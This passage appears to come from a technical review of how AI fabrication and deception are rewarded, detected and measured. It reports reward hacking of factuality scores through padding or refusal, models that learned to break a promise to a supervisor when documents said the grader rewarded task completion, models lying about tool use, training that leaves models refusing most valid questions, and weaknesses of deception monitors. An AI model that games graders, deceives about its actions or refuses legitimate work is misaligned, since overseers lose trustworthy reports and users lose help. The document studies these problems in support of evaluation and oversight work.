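Models can also raise scores meant to reward factual accuracy without becoming more accurate. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty et al., 2026) reproduced five methods that train models on such scores and applied each to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. None substantially improved on the original model in a common set of tests.

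One method, FactGRPO, uses a reward whose main term is

supported claims ÷ (1 + all claims)

An answer with two supported claims scores 2/3, or 0.67. Adding eight true but irrelevant claims raises the score to 10/11, or 0.91. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), which introduced the method, warned that a detailed, accurate answer could stray from the question. The reward includes a separate term for relevance, but Amatya and colleagues found that the factuality term outweighed it.

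In one reproduction, 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained irrelevant true claims, which was at the bottom of the 36% to 46% range for methods that gave long answers. The reward allows padding, but this run does not show that the model learned to pad.

Brevity and refusal can also raise a score. A method called FAITH reduced the average number of supported claims per biography from 12 to 0.4, and had the highest precision. A published model trained with another method, KnowRL, declined most questions on a factual quiz, and its score rose from 2.0 to 5.7 because the metric excludes refusals.

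A developer can change a model's score by changing the source its answers are checked against. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that gave long answers. They ran each training method only once, on one small model and with less computation than the original papers used, so the methods might do better at full scale.

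### Learning what the grader rewards

A model may also learn to respond to information about the grader, the process that scores its answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to measure because an honest model and a reward-seeking one behave the same way wherever the grader rewards honesty.

To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents, with a different set for each copy. One set described a grader that rewarded completing the task at all costs and a company leadership that wanted honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task.

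The models came from two stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time after documents in which the grader rewarded completion, and 24% after documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, gives a simpler example. When asked for a random odd number, a late version of the model answered 4. The prompt contained a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers.

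These experiments tested versions of o3 other than the one OpenAI released, and did not involve missing images or fabrication detectors. They suggest a risk for developers who use such detectors in training. A model could learn to avoid fabrication only when there are signs of a detector, and its test scores would look the same as an honest model's. Højmark and colleagues warn that further training against bad behaviour might then change only what the model has learned about the grader.

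### Rewarding the admission

Training can also reduce fabrication, as OpenAI found when it rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting that it could not complete a task. The training included broken tools, missing inputs, and coding tasks that required a network connection or hardware the model did not have.

Gpt-5-thinking had a much lower rate of deception than o3 on missing charts and broken browsing tools, and its rate was also lower on coding tasks, at 17% compared with 47%. The rate was lower for ten of the 11 kinds of obstacle. The gain was smaller on AbstentionBench, a set of questions that are ambiguous or have no answer. Gpt-5-thinking recognised 53% of the cases where it should abstain, compared with 44% for o3. The training may therefore help less with problems unlike those it covered.

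OpenAI also ran a monitor over a large sample of conversations representative of ordinary use. The monitor read the models' written reasoning and flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. On an internal test set, its precision was 81% and its recall 84%. One category of flagged responses, in which the model decided not to cite sources despite being told to, became more common, but in many of those cases the model had no relevant source to cite.

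This training avoided a weakness of the rating and scoring methods. OpenAI had created the obstacles, so it knew which tasks were impossible and did not have to infer this from the answer's style.

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) found that when developers have only a detector to rely on, training against it can produce either honesty or errors that it misses, depending partly on its recall. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) notes that false positives can also do harm, because penalising honest answers distorts the training labels.

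### Remedies and their limits

Kalai and colleagues propose changing existing benchmarks so that each question includes a confidence target, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With a target of 90%, the penalty is 9 points, and answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the chance of being right is above 90%.

Penalizing wrong answers discourages wild guesses but not safe ones, because the penalty doesn't depend on whether the model observed anything. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9, and 95% of patients have no pneumothorax, a model that hasn't seen the X-ray still averages 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points by answering "no".

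Giving credit for abstaining has the same limit. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate credit could reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Too much credit encourages false abstention, but other training choices also matter. KnowRL gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has the higher expected score when the chance of being right is above two-thirds. Even so, when Amatya and colleagues used the published learning rate or skipped the preparatory training stage, the model ended up refusing almost everything.

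A more direct remedy is to tie the reward to whether the input was present. The developer removes some films and rewards the model for reporting that they are missing and for reading the remaining films correctly. The developer must remove films often enough to matter. If only one training example in 200 lacks its film, a model that never reports a missing film loses at most 0.5% of the available reward.

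The developer also needs to include films from the wrong patient, because Ahmed and colleagues found that training with blank images alone did not teach a model to reject another patient's scan. A model that always answers "no" would still earn most of the reward for the correct films, as in the pneumothorax example. Asking the same question about equal numbers of films with different findings would remove that advantage.

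Developers can also hold back a second detector that plays no part in training or in choosing drafts. In the example with eight drafts, a fabrication passes the first detector 57% of the time. If the second also misses 10% of fabrications, and its misses are independent of the first's, a fabrication passes both only 5.7% of the time. Two detectors that rely on citations would probably miss many of the same fabrications, so a log or an input-removal test would make a better second check. The second detector loses its independence if developers keep using its results to decide which version of a model to release.

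## Which false-positive rates matter

How low a detector's false-positive rate must be depends mainly on how rare fabrications are in ordinary traffic and on what happens after the detector flags an output.

### From test scores to precision

Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. A share b of all answers is fabricated and the detector flags a share r of those, so correct flags make up br of all answers. The remaining 1 − b are sound and the detector flags a share f of them, which adds (1 − b)f in false alarms. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags:

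precision = br ÷ [br + (1 − b)f]

Suppose 2% of 10,000 answers are fabricated, and a detector has a recall of 84% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It flags 168 of the 200 fabrications and 490 of the 9,800 sound answers, so only 26% of its 658 flags are correct. The table gives the precision for other rates, with recall still at 84%.

| Base rate | f = 5% | f = 1% | f = 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 99% | over 99% |
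| 2% | 26% | 63% | 81% |
| 0.2% | 3% | 14% | 30% |

Many test sets resemble the top row, because researchers need plenty of fabrications to measure recall. In the set that Valjakka and colleagues labelled by hand, for example, 38% to 51% of each model's answers were hallucinated. Precision on a balanced test is therefore a poor guide to precision in ordinary traffic.

In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested tools for detecting fabricated references on a set in which just over half were fabricated. Claude Opus 4.7 had a recall of 90.6% and a false-positive rate of 15.4%, and so a precision of 87%. At a base rate of 2%, which they consider realistic for conference submissions, its precision would be 11% and GPT-5.1's would be 4%.

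The best of the independent tools at that base rate was Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 16%, although it caught fewer than half the fabrications. Dividing correct flags by false alarms shows why:

correct flags ÷ false alarms = [b ÷ (1 − b)] × (r ÷ f)

At any given base rate, the detector with the highest ratio of recall to false-positive rate has the highest precision. Gemini's ratio was 9.5 and Claude's was 5.9. A quick test of whether a detector is usable is whether at least half its flags are right. This requires a false-positive rate f of no more than br ÷ (1 − b), where b is the base rate and r is recall. In the first example, that limit is about 1.7%.

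*Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) measured the effect outside AI, using a program that looked for economic announcements in sudden price moves of stock-index futures. Official calendars showed which detections were real. Precision was 100% on a set of dates that all had an announcement, 91% where 82% of dates had one, and 18.3% where 10.5% did. Averaging the two higher results would have given an estimate of 95.5% for the last set, while the formula predicted 17.7%.

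The 100% is uninformative because a detector cannot raise a false alarm on a set with no negatives. Huang and colleagues argue that recall and the false-positive rate carry over to new data but precision does not. In their data, however, recall also fell, from 90% on the first set of dates to about 66% on the last. This drop matters less than the base rate, because the predicted precision is still about 20% when calculated with the average recall from the other two sets.

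### When the false-positive rate changes

A false-positive rate is an average over the sound answers in a test, and some sound answers are much easier to mistake for fabrications than others. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) covers the related problem of detecting agents that attackers have taken over. One detector had an AUC of 0.879, but at a base rate of 2% its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each correct flag.

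That figure came from a mixture of ordinary harmless runs and harder ones. Precision was 11.7% with only the ordinary runs and 3.9% with only the hard ones. If recall was the 80% the researchers aimed for, the false-positive rates were about 12% and 40%. A fabrication detector's false-positive rate is likely to vary in the same way, since genuine but uncited X-ray readings are much harder for it than well-sourced encyclopedia answers. A test without such readings would make the detector look safer for a clinic than it is.

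The rate can also change when the detector seems unchanged. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger found that rewording the prompt shifted a model's false-positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 41% to 76% on references to more recent papers, many of which may not have been in its training data. *HALLMARK* reports a rate of 7.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 in May 2026 and 15.4% in a repeat test that September, and attributes the difference to changes in the hosted service.

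A test set can also make detection too easy. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) examined HaluBench, a benchmark in which a detector must judge whether a source supports an answer. A simple word-based classifier reached an AUC of 0.84 on the original answers without seeing the sources. It must have learned differences in wording between the benchmark's supported and unsupported answers, and those differences may not exist in ordinary traffic.

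### Base rates in ordinary use

The base rate is harder to find than a detector's test scores because measuring it requires examining real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using a GPT-5 model to grade ChatGPT replies. The table shows how many replies per 100,000 fell into each of four of their categories.

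| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 207 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 322 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256 | 259 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 35 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had run a search. Lying about tools is the category closest to fabricated observation, though the match isn't exact. GPT-5.4 lies about tools at a rate of about 0.2%, which corresponds to the bottom row of the precision table.

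The rate of lying about tools tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. A detector with a recall of 84% and a false-positive rate of 0.4% would have had a precision of 12% on GPT-5.2 and 30% on GPT-5.4. The detector would have seemed to improve only because the newer model lied about tools more often.

These counts probably miss most fabricated images, because the study left out conversations with file attachments. They also include the grader's mistakes. If no model ever lied about its tools, a grader with a false-positive rate of 0.2% would still report about 200 cases per 100,000 replies.

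Williams and colleagues also tried to predict the rates before release. They took conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply and graded the results. For GPT-5.4, this predicted 198 cases of lying about tools per 100,000, close to the 207 they later observed. But it predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking, about a twentieth of the observed rate. Rates also changed while a single model was in use, so a developer would need to keep measuring them after release.

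### OpenAI's production monitor

OpenAI's monitor of model reasoning flagged 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's responses in ordinary use. Its precision of 81% and recall of 84% come from an internal dataset, and OpenAI did not publish what share of those conversations were deceptive. Precision depends on that share, so the 81% may not hold in ordinary use.

Suppose the monitor's 81% precision and 84% recall hold in ordinary traffic. Of the 2.1% of responses it flags, 81% would be deceptive, or 1.7% of all responses. Those would be 84% of all deceptive responses, so the base rate of deception would be about 2%. The remaining flags, 0.4% of all responses, would be false alarms, so the false-positive rate would also be about 0.4%.

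If half the conversations in the internal dataset were deceptive, the monitor's 81% precision and 84% recall would imply a false-positive rate of about 20%. At that rate it would have flagged at least a fifth of ordinary responses, ten times as many as it did. Any deceptive share above about 10% also contradicts the observed flag rate. Either the dataset contained few deceptive conversations, or its honest conversations were harder to judge than ordinary ones.

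In the second case, the precision in ordinary traffic is unknown. At 84% recall, every combination in this table would produce flags on 2.1% of responses.

| False-positive rate | Base rate of deception | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 2.0% | 81% |
| 1.0% | 1.3% | 53% |
| 1.5% | 0.7% | 29% |
| 2.0% | 0.1% | 5% |

People could settle the question by checking a random sample of the flagged responses. To confirm the recall, they would also have to check unflagged responses, reading thousands at these base rates to find a few dozen misses.

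The comparison between models is more secure. The monitor flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. If its recall and false-positive rate are the same for both models, false alarms cannot explain that gap. With a false-positive rate of 0.4%, however, the monitor's precision would be 92% for o3 and 81% for gpt-5-thinking.

The 84% recall may not apply to fabricated observations, because OpenAI's dataset combined several kinds of deception, some of them minor. OpenAI defines deception as a mismatch between a model's response and its reasoning or actions. If a model describes the missing X-ray the same way in its reasoning and its answer, there is little mismatch for the monitor to detect.

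The choice of categories and traffic also affects the base rate. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 was deceptive in 1.6% of traffic before its full release, a figure that includes lies about tool results and fabricated citations. Williams and colleagues measured separate rates of deceptive behaviour for the same model, and those rates add up to less than 1%.

### Errors over many claims

A detector that checks each claim separately has many chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 2% of sound claims and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one claim in a sound answer with 20 claims is

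1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33, or 33%

A detector that wrongly flags 2% of sound claims will flag at least one claim in about 10% of sound five-claim answers, so it penalises long answers. To keep that rate at 1% for 20-claim answers, it could wrongly flag only about one sound claim in 2,000.

Reference checking has the same problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the lowest false-positive rates in *HALLMARK*, at 5%, but if its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag at least one reference in 87% of honest papers with 40 references.

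One remedy is to flag an answer only when several of its claims fail. In the 20-claim example, requiring two failures cuts the false-positive rate from 33% to 6%, and requiring three cuts it to 0.7%. This works well for an invented X-ray report because every finding is fabricated, so a detector that catches 60% of fabricated claims will almost certainly catch at least three of 20.

Requiring two failures before flagging an answer works badly when the answer contains only one fabricated claim, such as "I ran the tests" at the end of an otherwise accurate report. If the other 19 claims are sound, the detector flags the answer only 21% of the time under this rule, compared with 73% when one failure is enough. A developer could avoid this problem by checking claims about actions separately against the log.

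Errors within an answer are correlated. For example, a judge that misinterprets a radiology abbreviation may reject every sentence that contains it. With a false-positive rate of 2% per claim, the rate for a 20-claim answer would be 33% if errors were independent and 2% if all the claims always passed or failed together. The real rate probably lies between these figures, so developers should measure it on whole answers.

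### Combining the three signals

A developer can also combine the checks for evidence density, support and confidence. Suppose each has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and their errors are independent. The table gives the results for different rules, with precision at a base rate of 2%.

| Flag an answer if it fails | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular check | 80% | 5% | 25% |
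| Any of the three | 99% | 14% | 12% |
| At least two | 90% | 0.7% | 72% |
| All three | 51% | 0.01% | 99% |

Requiring two failures looks better than any single check on every measure, but that calculation assumes the three signals are independent. They all come from the same text, so one way of writing can affect all of them. An invented X-ray report may contain precise measurements, cite five real guidelines and use the confident tone of a radiologist. The citations raise its evidence density and make its confidence seem justified. A support checker that mostly matches medical terms would also pass it, although a strict one would not. If 15% of fabrications passed all three checks this way, flagging on any single failure would catch at most 85%, not 99%.

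False alarms also overlap, since a genuine X-ray reading with no citations can fail all three checks. If readings that do so make up 4% of sound answers, the false-positive rate for "all three" is at least 4%, about 300 times the figure in the table, and precision falls from 99% to about 21%.

In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger let models look up references in several databases, and the models tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing. Each database lacks some real papers, so this produced many false alarms. GPT-5.1's recall rose from 84% to 97%, but its false-positive rate also rose, from 41% to 48%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's false-positive rate more than tripled.

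The researchers recommend flagging a reference only if every source lacks it or the details conflict, and sending the remaining doubtful cases to a person. They also tested a rule-based program that settled the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to Claude Sonnet 4.6. This combination had a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 3.7%, which gives a precision of about 35% at a base rate of 2%. They regard these results as an upper bound on performance because they developed the program alongside the benchmark.

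A similar sequence could work for fabricated observations. Reviewers would first check the log to identify answers that describe a file that never arrived. They could then look for misrouted scans with a slower check, such as comparing the film with the patient's record.

### What each error costs

Let M be the cost of missing a fabrication and A the cost of a false alarm. If an answer has probability p of being fabricated, letting it through costs pM on average and flagging it costs (1 − p)A. Flagging is cheaper when

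p > A ÷ (A + M)

This assumes that a flag prevents all the harm and that a correct flag costs nothing. Under the same assumptions, a detector does more good than harm overall if brM is greater than (1 − b)fA. The highest worthwhile false-positive rate is therefore

f = [br ÷ (1 − b)] × (M ÷ A)

The next table applies both formulas to three uses, with invented costs and a recall of 84%.

| Use | M ÷ A | Flag if p is above | Highest f at b = 2% | Highest f at b = 0.2% |
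|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology report, staff check each flag | 99 | 1% | Any | 17% |
| Casual chat, user sees a warning | 2 | 33% | 3.4% | 0.34% |
| Automatic block, nobody reviews it | 1/9 | 90% | 0.19% | 0.02% |

In the radiology case, a false alarm takes a minute of someone's time, while a miss could lead to the wrong treatment. The 2% base rate is above the 1% threshold, so staff should check every report. Since the check consists of confirming that the right film arrived, software could do most of it.

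A detector with a false-positive rate of 5% would be worth using for those reports but do more harm than good in the casual chat. Even a rate of 0.4% would be too high for the automatic block, because 19% of the blocked answers would be sound and the block needs a precision above 90%. What the system does with a flagged answer matters more here than the subject. If a hospital system silently withheld flagged reports, a false alarm would no longer be a minor problem, because it could hide a genuine collapsed lung.

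A false alarm can also harm someone other than the user. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger point out that flagging a citation accuses a named author, so they recommend treating each flag as a prompt for human review. The ICLR 2026 conference rejected papers with confirmed fabricated references after an automated check, and reported a significant false-positive rate.

Reviewers' time is also limited. The first detector in this section raises 658 flags per 10,000 answers. If staff can examine only 200 of them, they should start with the highest scores, and the precision among those 200 matters more than the precision across all 658.

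To use the threshold for p, a developer needs a real probability. Volodichev and colleagues warn that their detector's scores need separate calibration before anyone reads them as probabilities of error. Scores calibrated on a balanced test also need adjusting for the base rate. If 90% of answers with a certain score are fabricated on such a test, the odds are 9 to 1. At a base rate of 2%, those odds shrink by a factor of 49 and the probability falls to about 16%, which is high enough to flag the radiology report but not the casual chat.

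### Fewer mirages, more refusals

Ahmed and colleagues measured several of these trade-offs on image models. They first compared their automated judges with two human annotators, who labelled 420 responses without knowing the model configuration or the judges' verdicts. A third person resolved disagreements. The judge given a caption of the image had 95.7% recall and 60.4% precision, while the judge given only the response had 96.1% recall and 48.3% precision.

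Both judges therefore overestimate how often models produce mirages. The text-only judge often missed a model's statement that the image was unrelated to the question. The other judge found that 190 original-model responses to wrong images of the same kind acknowledged the problem, but the text-only judge classified 134 of them as mirages. Asadi and colleagues had written the text-only judge's instructions for missing images, not wrong ones.

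The judges' errors probably matter most for the best models. A model that produced no mirages would still score at the judge's false-positive rate. Multiplying every score by the same factor would not correct this, because a judge's precision falls as mirages become rarer. However, the five configurations that the annotators checked kept the same ranking under human labels.

Ahmed and colleagues then compared ways to reduce mirages in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One was a gate that uses SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to reject poor matches. Another used a probe of Qwen's internal activations. They also tried telling Qwen to abstain when the image did not support the question, and having it classify the image's support before answering. The last column gives the number of extra refusals on valid images for each mirage prevented, assuming that 2% of images are unusable.

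| Method | Mirages on unusable images | False abstention | Extra refusals per mirage prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.7% | 1.6% | – |
| Image-matching gate | 6.0% | 25.8% | 31 |
| Training to decline, one run | 6.0% | 29.2% | 35 |
| Activation probe | 5.4% | 38.2% | 46 |
| Instruction to abstain | 7.0% | 38.0% | 47 |
| Classifying support first | 0.8% | 71.4% | 78 |

Of 1,000 questions, 20 would have unusable images and 980 would have valid ones. The gate would prevent about eight mirages and cause 237 extra refusals. Classifying support first would nearly eliminate mirages, but the model would refuse most of the questions it should answer. If we weigh mirages against refusals as in the radiology example, every method would still be worthwhile, provided that a refusal only sends the film to a person. No method would be worthwhile in the casual chat.

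The gate matches the trained model on mirages but gives fewer correct answers on valid images. On those images, the original model answered 55% of the questions correctly, the trained model 45%, the model with the probe 40%, and the model with the gate 38%. A gate can only discard answers, whereas training can also change them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the lowest original mirage rate of the models tested, which favours the gate because it doesn't change the model's behaviour on images it accepts. When false abstention rates were equal, the trained model had clearly fewer mirages in nine of 13 comparisons, and the gate had clearly fewer in one.

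Results varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random seed. On the held-out test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's false abstention rate ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% over four seeds. With InternVL3-8B, one seed gave a mirage rate of 13.5% and a false abstention rate of 6.2%, while another gave 2.9% and 44.3%. The second run looks much better on mirage rate alone, but its accuracy on valid images was 36%, compared with 50% for the first.

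The runs seem to differ mainly in how readily the model declines, which a developer can adjust afterwards. Ahmed and colleagues lowered the score of the token that begins a refusal, which cut one run's false-abstention rate from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised its mirage rate from 6.0% to 10.3%. At equal false-abstention rates, the mirage rates of two runs differed by at most 2.7 points, compared with 8.1 before the adjustment. A fair comparison of methods therefore requires mirage rates measured at the same false-abstention rate.

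### How the definition changes the error rate

The false-positive rate also depends on which answers count as sound. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged far fewer answers when Valjakka and colleagues told it to look only for contradictions and false specifics (factual correctness) instead of anything a short reference answer did not support (reference faithfulness).

The size of the change varied between judges. The table compares four judges with human labels based on factual correctness, using rates calculated from the published error counts for all 900 answers.

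| Judge | False positives, faithfulness | False positives, correctness | Recall, faithfulness | Recall, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 15% | 99% | 88% |
| GPT-5-mini | 51% | 12% | 96% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17% | 11% | 89% | 86% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43% | 5% | 73% | 35% |

At a base rate of 2%, changing the definition would raise GPT-5.4's precision from under 3% to 11%. Claude Opus 4.7 changed much less, apparently because it did not treat every missing detail as an error even under the stricter wording. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, raised fewer false alarms with the new instructions, mainly because it flagged far fewer answers overall.

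To check whether the length of the instructions caused the difference, the researchers gave GPT-5-mini a more detailed faithfulness prompt and a shorter correctness prompt. The extra detail did not noticeably improve agreement with the annotators, and the shorter correctness prompt did no worse than the original, so the difference came from the definition.

Neither definition fits fabricated observations. Under factual correctness, for example, correctly flagging a report that was invented but happens to be true would be counted as a false positive. Labels for fabrication have to come from a record of the input the model received.

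The definition of a false positive can also change which detector ranks first. In *HALLMARK*, the sequence of two checks ranked above the rule-based program alone when references that gave wrong details for real papers counted as fabricated. When the researchers instead counted flags on four types of these errors as false positives, the rule-based program ranked higher.

### What a detector's report should state

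Valjakka and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers state how they define hallucination and check automated labels against a small set of human labels. For fabricated observations, the definition should cover cases where the input is missing, wrong or partial, and specify how to treat hedged answers and invented details that happen to be true.

The report should give recall and the false-positive rate separately, for both claims and whole answers. It should describe the sound answers in the test and give separate rates for the difficult kinds, such as uncited observations and one-word replies. Precision is useful only alongside the base rate. If the base rate in ordinary traffic is unknown, a table of precision at several plausible base rates is more informative than a single figure.

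Measuring a low false-positive rate accurately requires a large test. If a detector flags two of 500 sound answers, its measured rate is 0.4%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 1.4%. With a recall of 84% and a base rate of 2%, its precision could be from 54% to 94%. If it flags 20 of 5,000 sound answers, the interval narrows to between 0.26% and 0.62%, and the precision range to between 74% and 87%.

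Evaluators should also state how they count cases that the detector leaves undecided. The rule-based program in *HALLMARK* returned no verdict on 14% of references. Its recall is 82% if those count as passes and 99% if they are left out. A detector can appear highly accurate by leaving the hard cases undecided, so evaluators should report the share of cases it decided and its results under both counting rules.

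Finally, the report should give the threshold, the exact prompt, the versions of the detector and the models it checked, and the date of the test. The date matters because a clinic that adopted Claude Opus 4.7 as a reference checker based on the May results would have received more than twice as many false alarms in September as it expected.
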